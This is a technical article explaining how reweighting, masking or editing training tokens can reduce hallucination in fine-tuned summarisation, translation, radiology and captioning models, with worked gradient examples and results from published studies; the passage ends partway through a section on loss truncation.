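# Reweighting the training loss to reduce hallucination in fine-tuned generative models, and what it costs

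## How ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to add unsupported words

Loss reweighting is a way of fine-tuning a generative model so that some words in its training texts count for more than others. Researchers use it to reduce hallucination, which in tasks such as summarising an article, answering from retrieved documents or describing a picture means output that the input does not support. Developers usually prepare a model for such a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on pairs. Each pair consists of a source (the article, documents or picture) and a reference, the text that the model should learn to produce for that source. Many references contain things that their sources lack, and ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to produce such things too. Reweighting keeps the pairs but gives less weight to the unsupported words. It is hard to find those words and to avoid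 losing useful detail along with them.

An invented pair shows the problem.

> Source: Councillors voted on Tuesday to approve a new £4 million bridge over the river. Work will start in the spring.
>
> Reference: Leeds council has approved a £4 million bridge.

Nothing in the source indicates that the bridge is in Leeds. The journalist who wrote the reference knew where the council was based, but the model has only the source's two sentences.

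### Why the training loss favours guessing

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next in the reference and adds up the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the source, $y_t$ is the reference's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, called the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.10, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 6.9 at a probability of 0.001.

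During training, the model predicts each token from $y_{<t}$, the reference's own preceding words, and never from words it has produced itself. This practice is called teacher forcing. The model therefore learns to predict "council" after "Leeds" whether or not it would have written "Leeds" itself. No term in the sum compares a finished output with the source, so maximising the likelihood of a reference doesn't necessarily reward a model for sticking to its input, as Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, say that teacher forcing makes the model imitate its training data blindly, including the noise.

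Suppose the training set holds many stories about unnamed councils, and 70% of their references open with the name of a city. Cross-entropy over those stories is lowest when the model puts a total probability of 0.70 on city names, divided according to how often each city occurs. A cautious model that always opened with "A council" would have a high loss on 70% of the stories, so guessing a city gives a lower loss overall. When the next unnamed council is in Hull, the model names some other city, because it has learned the journalists' habit of naming a city but lacks their information about which city it was.

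### How often references contain more than their sources

XSum, a standard dataset for news summarisation, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the journalist's introductory sentence, and the rest of the article serves as the source. An introductory sentence tends to name people and places that the rest of the article doesn't identify again, so this split is likely to produce reference summaries with unsupported details, like the one about Leeds.

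Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark unsupported words in the reference summaries of 500 XSum articles. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one word. "Extrinsic" errors, which add content absent from the article, appeared in 73.1% of references, while 7.4% had "intrinsic" errors, which distort something the article contains. The annotators also marked summaries from four models trained on XSum and found unsupported words in 73.1% to 79.3% of them, about the same rate as in the references.

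The models add unsupported words at the same rate as the journalists, but the quality of the additions differs. The researchers assumed the journalists' additions were true and didn't check them, but they did check the models' additions, with access to Wikipedia and web search. Of the best model's summaries, 73.1% contained unsupported words, and only 7.8% contained unsupported words but were still true.

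Matching error rates alone don't prove that the references cause the models' errors, and the references clearly don't account for all intrinsic errors, in which a model misrepresents what it has read. These errors appeared in 16.9% to 19.9% of the models' summaries, more than twice the rate in the references. Reweighting the references, however carefully, won't stop a model from making them.

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) sorted by hand the errors made by BART, a widely used pretrained summariser, after training on XSum. Of these errors, 60% were extrinsic. Models trained on CNN/Daily Mail, where the references stay much closer to the wording of the articles, made errors in only 14% of summaries, and most of those were intrinsic. Goyal and Durrett give the same explanation as above, that training on an unsupported word encourages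 the model to invent.

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, ran a cruder test on more datasets. They took 100 references from each of five and counted those with a name, date, number or medical condition that the source lacked:

| Dataset | Kind of text | References with an unsupported entity, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | one-sentence news summaries | 83 |
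| MedEasi | simplified medical sentences | 80 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | news highlights | 74 |
| Cochrane | plain-language medical summaries | 68 |
| ASSET | simplified general sentences | 14 |

The figure for CNN/Daily Mail is hard to reconcile with Goyal and Durrett's good opinion of those references. The method is probably the reason. Software searches the source for each entity in the reference, so longer references have more chances to fail, and a full name could presumably fail if the article gives only a surname.

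Some training references contain details that their sources lack. One XSum source describes two buses burning in the car park of a Holiday Inn on Hope Street, and its reference adds that this happened in Belfast city centre. In the Cochrane data, many references include a stock phrase saying that the evidence is current to some date, though their sources give no date. Models trained on these references learn the phrase and then have to make up a date. For a single review of a treatment in pregnancy, one model dated the evidence to February 2019, another dated it to September 2016, and a third gave both May 2017 and, a little later, March 2017.

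Radiology offers evidence closer to an experiment. Radiologists usually read a chest X-ray beside the patient's earlier ones and write things like "improved since the prior study", but developers train models on those reports with only the new image as source. Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, found that 43.0% of their model's reports referred to earlier scans it had never received. When they deleted the sentences with such references from the training reports and retrained the model, the invented references fell by 99.8%, and the model's score for correct diagnoses fell by 4.0%. Because they changed the training texts, this is very direct evidence that the references in those texts taught the model to invent its own.

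The 99.8% figure warrants some caution because Quigley and colleagues used the same pattern matcher to clean the training reports and to count the hallucinations afterwards. The matcher looked for sentences containing "prior" or "compar". The sample report they print from their final model, trained on the cleaned text, still describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance", which is a comparison with an earlier scan that uses neither term.

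Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, used a broader list of 33 words and phrases, including "stable", "unchanged" and "new". They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model that reads images and text, on single images. It used such wording in 22.9% of the findings sections it wrote and in 43.8% of the impressions (the short conclusions). This list probably overcounts, since "increased" can describe a single image. They then trained the same model with the patient's history and earlier studies in its input wherever those existed. Tested without any of that material, it used the wording in 10.7% of findings and 25.8% of impressions. Enlarging the source thus helped, as cutting the reference did, since whether a word is unsupported depends on the model's input.

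The problem persists in larger models. A January 2026 survey, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, still lists "source-reference divergence" among the causes of hallucination. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites findings that even openly available language models now write better summaries than the references in the standard datasets, and builds its training data from model-written summaries instead.

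### What a loss weight does

The weighted loss adds one number per token:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

When every $w_t$ is 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning. Setting $w_t$ to 0 for chosen tokens, called masking, removes them from the loss. Weights between 0 and 1 reduce a token's contribution, and weights above 1 increase it. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, use a loss of this form for image description and scale the weights to average 1, so lowering some weights raises others.

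To see what a weight does to "Leeds", one has to look at the gradient. Before it computes probabilities, the model gives each vocabulary token $k$ a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The loss at position $t$ is then $w_t(-z_{y_t} + \log \sum_j e^{z_j})$. Holding $w_t$ fixed and differentiating with respect to $z_k$ gives

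$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial z_k} = w_t\,(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y_t])$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 for the reference's token and 0 for all others. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative value means that the token's score goes up.

Say that "Leeds" is a single token and that the model, about to write the first word of its summary, gives "A" a probability of 0.60, "Leeds" 0.10, "York" 0.05 and everything else 0.25 in total. The gradients are:

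| Loss weight on "Leeds" | "Leeds" | "A" | "York" | all others together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | +0.60 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.27 | +0.18 | +0.015 | +0.075 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At full weight, training pulls "Leeds" up hard and pushes down "A", which was the faithful way to begin. At 0.3 it does exactly the same thing with 30% of the force. At 0 the position teaches nothing in either direction. (Teacher forcing still places "Leeds" in front of the model when it learns to predict "council".)

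So a lower weight never pushes a word down. It weakens the pull towards the word, and if this pair were the only one in the training set, a weight of 0.3 would still drive the probability of "Leeds" towards 1, just more slowly. The weight makes a lasting difference only because other examples pull the other way. Go back to the stories about unnamed councils, where a share $q$ of references open with a city and the rest don't. If the city names carry weight $w$ and the other openings carry weight 1, the loss is lowest when the model names a city with probability

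$$\frac{wq}{wq + (1 - q)}$$

With $q = 0.7$, the probability that the model names a city is 0.70 at full weight, 0.41 at a weight of 0.3, and 0 under masking. The 0 depends on the 30% of references that don't name a city. If every reference named one, masking would leave the model with the same tendency to name a city that it had before fine-tuning.

A penalty is a different tool. It gives "Leeds" a positive gradient, so each update lowers the word's score whatever the other examples contain.

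### Faithful or factual

If the bridge is in Leeds, the reference is factual, because what it says is true, but unfaithful, because the source doesn't support it. A summary that began "York council" would be neither factual nor faithful. If the source had misprinted £5 million as £4 million, a summary that repeated the £4 million would be faithful but not factual.

Researchers disagree about whether adding true but unsupported details to a summary is a fault. Maynez and colleagues think it is acceptable when it improves the summary. Cao and colleagues argue the same, using the example of an article about asylum quotas that gives only the name "Mr Juncker". BART's summary wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", and the added details are correct and useful to the reader even though the article doesn't support them.

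Cao and colleagues extracted 2,838 entities (people, places, dates, numbers) from 800 summaries that BART wrote for XSum articles, and checked each one. The articles supported 67.69% of them. Another 15.54% were unsupported but true, 14.83% were unsupported and not factual, and 1.94% misused something in the article. Entities counted as not factual if the annotators could find no evidence either way. About half of the unsupported entities were therefore true, far more than the 7.8% above. Much of the gap arises because Maynez and colleagues counted a whole summary as false if it contained a single false detail, whereas Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately. The two studies also tested different models.

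Cao and colleagues found that much of the knowledge behind a model's correct guesses came from the fine-tuning data itself. They trained two fill-in-the-blank models, one on XSum and one on CNN/Daily Mail, and had each estimate the probability of entities that were true but unsupported. Many were highly probable under the XSum model and very improbable under the other. For the entities with the widest gap, they checked the ten most similar training articles in each dataset. Those entities appeared 2.19 times on average in the XSum material and 0.77 times in CNN/Daily Mail. Some of the training words that teach a model to invent a city also teach it Mr Juncker's job, so a method that lowers the weight of every unsupported token will suppress both the invention and the knowledge.

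### Measuring the result

The simplest measure of faithfulness checks only entities. Flores and Cohan define the hallucination rate as the percentage of outputs that contain at least one entity not in the source. They count only dates, numbers, proper nouns and, for medical text, specific conditions, so that synonyms don't count as hallucinations. By this measure, "Leeds council has approved a £4 million bridge" is a hallucination, but "Councillors reject £4 million bridge" is not, because its only entity, £4 million, is in the source.

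For images the usual measure is CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The original version of CHAIR covers 80 types of object from the COCO image collection. A list of synonyms maps words to types (so "player" becomes "person"), and an object counts as present if it appears in the image's labels or in any of its human-written captions. In one example, a caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the photograph has no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so the caption scores 0.33 on CHAIR_I and 1 on CHAIR_S. It scores 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to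 human captions, while a rival caption without the bench scores only 0.54. CHAIR does not check colours, actions or anything else outside its list of objects.

A captioner could also get a perfect CHAIR score by mentioning no objects, so researchers report object recall alongside it. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes object recall as a count of how many of the objects in the image's annotations the caption mentions. Shen and colleagues report CHAIR, object recall and response length.

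Other measures use a second model to judge faithfulness. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, GPT-4o marks the parts of a summary that are inconsistent with the source, and a summary with no marks counts as faithful. FaithScore, which Shen and colleagues also use, checks the separate facts in a description against the image. An older approach uses an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. Maynez and colleagues found that its scores correlated at 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with at most 0.20 for word overlap with the reference. They also warned that such a score is easy to game, since copying the article's first sentence always passes. Newer graders miss errors too. When Flores and Cohan tried GPT-4, it did not flag the unsupported dates in the Cochrane references.

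Copying lowers a model's score on measures of abstractiveness, typically the share of short word sequences in the output that don't occur in the source. Informativeness, meaning how much of the relevant content an output conveys, is harder to measure. For image descriptions, object recall and length are rough proxies. For summaries, the usual proxy is ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that an output shares with the reference. But the reference for the bridge summary includes the unsupported word "Leeds", so when ROUGE is computed on single words, "Leeds council has approved a £4 million bridge" gets 1.0. The faithful "A council has approved a £4 million bridge" gets 0.875, the same score as "York council has approved a £4 million bridge".

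## Masking the tokens that a detector marks as unsupported

The most direct use of a loss weight is to set it to 0 on every unsupported token. A developer runs a detector, a program that compares each reference with its source and labels every token as supported or unsupported. The developer then fine-tunes the model with a weight of 1 on supported tokens and 0 on the rest. The detector runs only once, before training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. On the bridge pair, a perfect detector would mask "Leeds" and leave every other word in the loss.

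Researchers built early systems of this kind in 2020 and 2021 for summarisers and translators that are long out of date. The error rates below date from that period, but a mask still acts on the loss in the same way.

### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector marks the names, dates and numbers in a reference that it can't match in the source, which is the same test used in Flores and Cohan's hallucination rate. *FACTPEGASUS* (Wan and Bansal, 2022) applies this rule to XSum. In one example, the article mentions a footballer called "Arteta", and the reference opens with "Former Arsenal midfielder Mikel Arteta". The full name fails the match, although the article is plainly about the same man. Like the hallucination rate, the rule also misses errors that involve no name or number.

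The second detector, from Goyal and Durrett, checks the grammatical links between words. A parser splits a sentence into pairs of words in which one depends on the other, such as "Leeds" on "council" and "council" on "approved". A pretrained language model reads the source and the summary together and produces a vector for each word. A small classifier then takes the vectors for two linked words and estimates whether the source supports the link between them. This catches errors made entirely of words from the source. In one example, the article mentions seven games and an arrest, but in the summary the games are arrested. The classifier accepts the link between "seven" and "games" but rejects the one between "arrested" and "games".

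Such a classifier needs labelled links to learn from. Goyal and Durrett first made errors artificially, by swapping names and numbers, inserting "not", or taking a paraphrasing model's tenth-best attempt. Detectors trained on these errors scored between 50.9% and 54.2% on real XSum summaries, on a measure where guessing gets 50%. They then used the words that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked, and labelled a link as bad if either of its words was marked. Training on only 2,000 summaries labelled this way raised accuracy to 78.7%. A classifier that was trained on the same summaries but judged each one as a whole reached 65.6%. On CNN/Daily Mail, the best detector trained on XSum labels scored only 55.9%.

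Masking requires labels on words, so Goyal and Durrett mark a word as unsupported if any link that touches it fails. This rule can also mask supported words. When the link between "Leeds" and "council" fails, the rule removes both words from the loss, so even a detector that judged every link correctly would mask "council" as well. For the masking experiment, they chose the version of the detector that did best on their test data, which inflates its scores. That version had a precision of 62.0% (the share of marked words that were unsupported) and a recall of 83.9% (the share of unsupported words that it marked).

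Suppose 40 of every 100 words are unsupported, which is close to the lowest rate annotators found among XSum summarisers. At that precision and recall, the detector marks 54 words, including 34 of the 40 unsupported words and about 20 of the 60 supported ones. Masking therefore removes most of the unsupported words from the loss, but also about a third of the supported ones.

Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, built a third kind of detector that needs no human labels. They make their own hallucinations in four steps:

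1. Take a reference and blank out or replace some of its words at random.
2. Have BART fill the gaps without access to the source, so that it has to invent something plausible.
3. Line up the new sentence with the original and label every word that differs as hallucinated.
4. Train a language model to predict those labels from the source and the altered sentence. (The original reference goes in too, with many words dropped at random, but the detector can work without it afterwards.)

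If the original is "A council has approved a £4 million bridge" and BART returns "A council has approved a new railway bridge", then "new" and "railway" get the label 1 and everything else gets 0. These labels are sometimes wrong. If BART replaces "approved" with "backed", the method labels a fair paraphrase as a hallucination. If the original reference opens with "Leeds" and that word is not blanked out, the method labels it as supported even when the source doesn't mention Leeds.

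Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on text from four summarisers and two translation systems. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are. For comparison, they also marked every word that had no synonym in the article. The last column below gives the F1 of marking every word, which has 100% recall and precision equal to the share of unsupported words.

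| Text tested | Unsupported words | Synonym matching, F1 | Trained detector, F1 | Marking every word, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, PtGen | 46.1% | 59.5 | 63.7 | 63.1 |
| XSum, TConvS2S | 52.9% | 63.7 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| XSum, TranS2S | 46.7% | 58.7 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| XSum, BERTS2S | 37.5% | 53.1 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| Translation, TranS2S | 18.1% | – | 65.8 | 30.7 |
| Translation, MBART | 11.1% | – | 41.9 | 20.0 |

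On summaries, the detector's F1 is about the same as that of a rule that marks every word as unsupported. This is partly because F1 penalizes over-marking only lightly when half the words are unsupported. The detector does discriminate, since it marks only 49% to 58% of the words, but an F1 in the sixties on XSum is much less impressive than it sounds. On translations, the detector scores far higher than the rule, and Zhou and colleagues later used it to train translation models.

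### Detection in 2026

Detectors have improved a good deal since then, mostly on the kind of text they were trained on. Huang and Lane (2026) gathered 6,461 human-labelled texts from six tasks for *SHAM-Bench*, including Zhou and colleagues' XSum labels, and ran seven detectors on them. Of the five that mark individual words or phrases, the best was a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on RAGTruth, with an overall F1 of 0.518. RAGTruth is a collection of model-written answers, summaries and descriptions in which annotators marked the unsupported passages. The model scored 0.835 on RAGTruth's own summaries but 0.357 on the XSum summaries. GPT-5-mini, prompted to reason and then list the unsupported passages, came second overall with 0.498, and its scores varied much less from task to task.

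Errors in the human labels may explain some of the shortfall. GPT-5-mini flagged text that overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 passages annotators had marked. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the passages it missed, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to annotator mistakes, but no person checked those classifications.

A specialist detector can do better on the kind of data it was trained for. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model, with a larger model supplying hints when the smaller one made mistakes. The trained model reached an F1 of 63.3 on RAGTruth, with a precision of 67.3% and a recall of 59.8%. GPT-5 with a prompt reached an F1 of 42.9 on the same test. GPT-5 found 71.1% of the unsupported text, but more than two thirds of the text it marked was supported.

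F1 scores from different papers aren't directly comparable, even for the same detector on the same data. On RAGTruth's summaries, LettuceDetect-large scores 0.695 in Huang and Lane's results and 0.446 in Dong and colleagues'. Huang and Lane average the score over texts, and they appear to give a perfect score when a text has no unsupported content and the detector marks nothing. Dong and colleagues measure the overlap in characters between the marked text and the text that is actually unsupported. Their measure is more relevant to masking because it tracks how much text the mask gets right.

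At a given precision, masking does more harm when unsupported words are more common. In RAGTruth, about 40 words in 1,000 are unsupported. At Dong and colleagues' precision and recall, a mask would cover about 36 of those 1,000 words, including 12 of the 960 supported ones. It would remove roughly 1% of the supported words from the loss, compared with a third in the XSum example, where the precision was only slightly lower. It would also leave 16 of the 40 unsupported words in the loss.

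*Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.689 for a 2-billion-parameter detector across documents, code and the output of software tools. The basic signal in *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) flags tokens on which the retrieved documents had little influence, without training a classifier on the wording. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) looks for mistakes in mathematics and code rather than lack of support in a source, but its experiments show that a detector can do much worse on text from a model whose output it was not trained on. One detector was trained on solutions written by GPT-4o-mini. On faulty solutions to a standard set of mathematics problems, its F1 was 64.6 when GPT-4o-mini had written them and 41.4 when Gemini 2.0 Flash had.

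That kind of drop matters for masking because the recent benchmarks consist of text written by models, while the references in many training sets were written by people. A good score on RAGTruth is not direct evidence of how well a detector works on journalists' summaries. A developer could get some direct evidence by labelling a few hundred of the actual references by hand and testing the detector on them.

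### Masking XSum

Goyal and Durrett applied their detector to XSum. Their loss weight, $M_i$, is 0 for words that the detector marks and 1 for the others. They trained BART on 50,000 examples in three ways: with the ordinary loss, with this mask, and with loss truncation, an earlier method that drops whole examples on which the model's loss is high. They then had each model summarise about 11,000 test articles and ran the detector on the summaries. For 50 articles, seven people also judged whether each summary was factual, scoring 1 for yes and 0 for no.

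| Training | Words marked by the detector | Summaries with a marked word | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4 |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1 |
| Detector mask | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5 |

The scores in the two middle columns come from the same detector that chose the mask, so they probably overstate the benefit. If the detector wrongly flags job titles, for example, the mask removes them from the loss and the trained model writes fewer of them. The detector then flags less, though the summaries are no more faithful than before. Errors that the detector misses stay in the training loss and go uncounted in the evaluation. The fall from 74.0% to 61.4% shows that the model learned to avoid what this detector flags, but a separate judge is needed to determine whether it also makes fewer errors.

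The human raters, a separate judge, also preferred the masked model, by 9.1 points. This figure is rough because it comes from only 50 articles, and it would move by 2 points if all seven raters changed their minds about one summary. The raters judged even the masked model's summaries factual less than half the time.

Goyal and Durrett didn't measure informativeness, so a model that had learned to say less would have scored well in all three columns of their results. Wan and Bansal did measure it when they applied the mask to a smaller version of BART to compare it with their own method. They scored the results with Goyal and Durrett's detector, a different automatic metric, FactCC, and human ratings of 100 documents.

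| Measure on XSum | Ordinary loss | Detector mask |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a word marked by Goyal and Durrett's detector | 60.7% | 35.5% |
| FactCC score (higher is better) | 24.0 | 25.4 |
| Human rating for factuality | 24.7 | 32.0 |
| Human rating for informativeness | 61.3 | 61.7 |
| ROUGE-L (overlap with the reference) | 33.8 | 31.8 |

The share of summaries marked as faulty by the detector that supplied the mask fell by two fifths, while FactCC's results barely changed. FactCC isn't reliable here either, because it was trained on artificial errors, and Goyal and Durrett had found that detectors trained on such errors performed close to chance on XSum. The remaining evidence is the human ratings, which rose by about 7 points, in line with the 9-point gain in the original study. Both gains are far smaller than the drop in the detector's count would suggest.

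The informativeness rating didn't fall, which is some evidence that the masked model wasn't just leaving things out. The lower ROUGE-L is hard to interpret, since ROUGE also falls when a summary leaves out a word like "Leeds". On Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, Wan and Bansal found that the masked model's gain in faithfulness came mostly with more copying from the article.

### Masking a translator's homework

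Zhou and colleagues applied masking to machine-generated training text. They wanted to translate Chinese patents into English but had only 870 translated patent sentences, plus several million sentences from law, news and film subtitles. A common remedy is self-training, in which a teacher model translates untranslated text and a student model trains on the result. Here the teacher translated 2.9 million patent sentences. A weak teacher adds words that the Chinese doesn't contain, and the student learns to do the same.

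Their detector marked such words in the teacher's translations, and they dropped those words from the student's loss. They call this "token loss truncation", although the detector's labels, not the size of the loss, determine which words are dropped. Self-training alone gave a BLEU score of 19.31 (BLEU measures overlap with human translations), and the detector marked 10.00% of the words in the student's output. Masking raised BLEU to 20.32 and cut the marked words to 6.37%. Combining masking with random noise in the Chinese sentences gave the best BLEU, 21.02, with 7.34% of the words marked.

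The percentages of marked words have the same flaw as in Goyal and Durrett's study, because one detector both chose the mask and scored the result. BLEU avoids this flaw by comparing the output with translations that the detector didn't affect, and it improved by about a point with or without the noise. This is good evidence that training on most of the masked words would have made the student worse.

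In a second experiment, they trained translators from Nepali and Sinhala into English on sentence pairs collected automatically from the web, many of them badly matched. With the 10 million best-scoring words of the Sinhala data, BLEU collapsed to 0.14 with ordinary training but was 5.18 with masking. The Nepali model deteriorated beyond 2 million words with or without masking, possibly because many of the "Nepali" sentences were in some other language, and masking leaves little to learn from when the two sentences in a pair are unrelated.

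### One weight for the whole example

A coarser scheme gives every token in a reference the same weight. Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*, multiply the loss of each training pair by a faithfulness score $z$ between 0 and 1:

$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i L_i$$

Here $m$ is the number of pairs in a batch and $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on pair $i$. If the bridge pair scores 0.3, the training signal for "Leeds" falls to 30% of its strength, and so do the signals for "approved" and "bridge". The scheme needs no word-level labels, which is an advantage in languages that have none. However, it also weakens training on supported words that share a pair with unsupported ones, though less than deleting the whole pair would.

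The scores come from a classifier called mFACT. To build it, Qiu and colleagues scored the XSum training set with four English faithfulness measures, including Goyal and Durrett's detector. They took the pairs with the highest and lowest average scores, machine-translated them into each target language, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Then they trained a summariser on weighted English examples and used it in six other languages without training it on any summaries in those languages.

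Averaged over the six languages, the output's mFACT score, which measures faithfulness, rose from 33.1 to 34.3, and its ROUGE-1 score rose from 24.8 to 25.4. But the mFACT score rose by 3.5 points in Chinese, hardly changed in Hindi, and fell by 1.9 points in French. Copying didn't explain the gains, because the share of two-word sequences absent from the article rose from 25.7% to 34.8%.

Human raters preferred the weighted model for both faithfulness and informativeness in all six languages, including French, where mFACT had scored it lower. But the comparison covered only nine documents per language, and the raters agreed with each other only modestly. mFACT's correlation with their preferences was 0.45. The results also raise doubts about mFACT, which supplied the weights.

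### Editing the reference instead

A developer can also remove the unsupported words that a detector finds in the reference and train on the rest with the ordinary loss. Wan and Bansal replace an unsupported name with a similar name of the same type if the article contains one, so "Mikel Arteta" becomes "Arteta". Otherwise, they delete the name and the words that depend on it. In the same reference, Arteta has taken up a coaching role at Manchester City, but the quoted parts of the article don't name that club. The edited version ends after "a coaching role".

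On XSum, substitution alone lowered the share of summaries with a word marked by Goyal and Durrett's detector from 59.3% to 55.1%. Combining it with deletion lowered the share to 39.0% and raised the FactCC score from 24.9 to 33.8. The finished FactPEGASUS system adds two training techniques, but they contribute little on these measures. People rated its factuality at 39.7, against 32.0 for the masked BART, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Its informativeness rating was 3 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. Wan and Bansal also tried a more aggressive editor that improved the automatic scores further, but they report that it can hurt informativeness.

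The comparison slightly favours editing, though the two systems also started from different pretrained models. Editing may work better because the edited reference shows the model a complete, faithful sentence that ends after "a coaching role", with the full stop there given full weight in the loss. Masking "Manchester City" only removes those two words from the loss, so the model gets no example of stopping early. If the mask misses the word "at", training still encourages the model to begin a phrase that needs a place name.

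Zhou and colleagues found that removing the marked words from their translations before training worked less well than masking them, probably because removal left too many broken sentences. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, ran into the same problem in radiology. They edited 103 X-ray reports by hand to remove comparisons with earlier scans, and trained a model on most of these to label each token as KEEP or REMOVE. On the held-out reports, the model had an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.56 for GPT-3, which they asked to rewrite the offending sentences.

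They ran the labelling model over 226,759 reports. Words that tend to signal a comparison, such as "unchanged" and "previous", fell from 259,376 occurrences to 82,074. Some of the remaining occurrences are harmless, since "degenerative changes in the spine" describes a single image. But the model also turned "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged" into "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours", with no verb. When a report's only description of the heart is "heart size is stable", no edit can recover the size. The medical annotators who prepared the test reports had to supply the heart's actual state. Quigley and colleagues avoided the grammatical problem by deleting whole sentences, which also removes any current finding that shares a sentence with a comparison.

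Masking keeps the sentence whole and doesn't require choosing a replacement for the unsupported word. Detector errors also do less harm under masking, because a supported word marked by mistake drops out of the loss but stays in the text, where it still helps the model predict the words after it.

### What a zero weight leaves in place

That surviving text has a drawback when the label is right. Under teacher forcing, the model still sees the masked "Leeds" as input, so the bridge pair trains it to write "council" after "Leeds". The faithful summary has "council" after "A", which this pair never trains. Names that span several tokens cause a similar problem. If the detector marks "Jean-Claude" but misses "Juncker", the model still learns to write "Juncker" after "Jean-Claude".

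Zhou and colleagues tested a way to reduce this effect. They blanked the model's internal representation of marked words at each layer, instead of dropping the loss on those words, so that later words could draw less on them. BLEU was 20.57, against 20.32 for masking the loss, and the share of marked words was nearly the same. With added noise, masking the loss did slightly better. Leaving the marked words in the context therefore seems to have done little harm, at least in translation. It may do more harm at the start of a summary, where the first few words set the subject for the rest of the sentence.

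Stock phrases are even harder to handle. An entity detector masks only the date in the Cochrane sentence about how current the evidence is. The model still learns to write the rest of the sentence, and then has to supply a date based on its earlier training. Preventing this would require masking the whole sentence, and even then the model would not learn what to write instead.

The other limit is that masking does not directly discourage a model from producing unsupported words if it has already learned to do so. Masked tokens contribute no gradient, so any correction has to come from other examples. Goyal and Durrett started with a BART that had already been fine-tuned on XSum, unsupported words included, and masked training reduced the share of marked words by about a quarter. Wan and Bansal applied the same mask to a BART that had not yet been trained on XSum, and the share fell by 61%,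 from 12.4% to 4.8%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the starting point may not be the whole explanation, because the models differ in size and the two baselines are far apart.

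## Deriving weights from the model's own loss

A detector must be trained on labelled or artificial errors, and its mistakes carry over into the mask. Fine-tuning already computes a loss for every token of every reference, which the developer can use instead of a detector. If unsupported words tend to have a high loss, giving high-loss tokens less weight will down-weight many of those words.

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, came to this idea by asking more generally which loss a developer should minimise when some references are bad.

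### Log loss and total variation distance

Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the distribution of references that people write for a source, and $\hat p$ the distribution of the model's outputs. Minimising the cross-entropy loss, also called log loss, is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\hat p) = -\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[\log \hat p] + \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[\log p_{\text{ref}}]$$

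The first term is the log loss, and the second doesn't depend on the model. If the model gives even one possible reference a probability of 0, the divergence is infinite. The model therefore has to put some probability on every kind of reference in the data, including those with invented details, which leaves less probability for good outputs.

Kang and Hashimoto illustrate this with a bell curve fitted to numbers. Most lie around 0, and a smaller group of bad ones lies well to the right. The curve with the lowest log loss stretches to cover both groups, and its peak is at about 3, where there is hardly any data. Picking the model's most probable output doesn't help, because that output is wrong.

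They prefer a measure based on how easily someone could tell the model's outputs from the references. Toss a fair coin to decide whether to show a judge a human reference or a model output, and let the best possible judge guess which it is. The total variation distance (TV) is 1 minus twice that judge's error rate:

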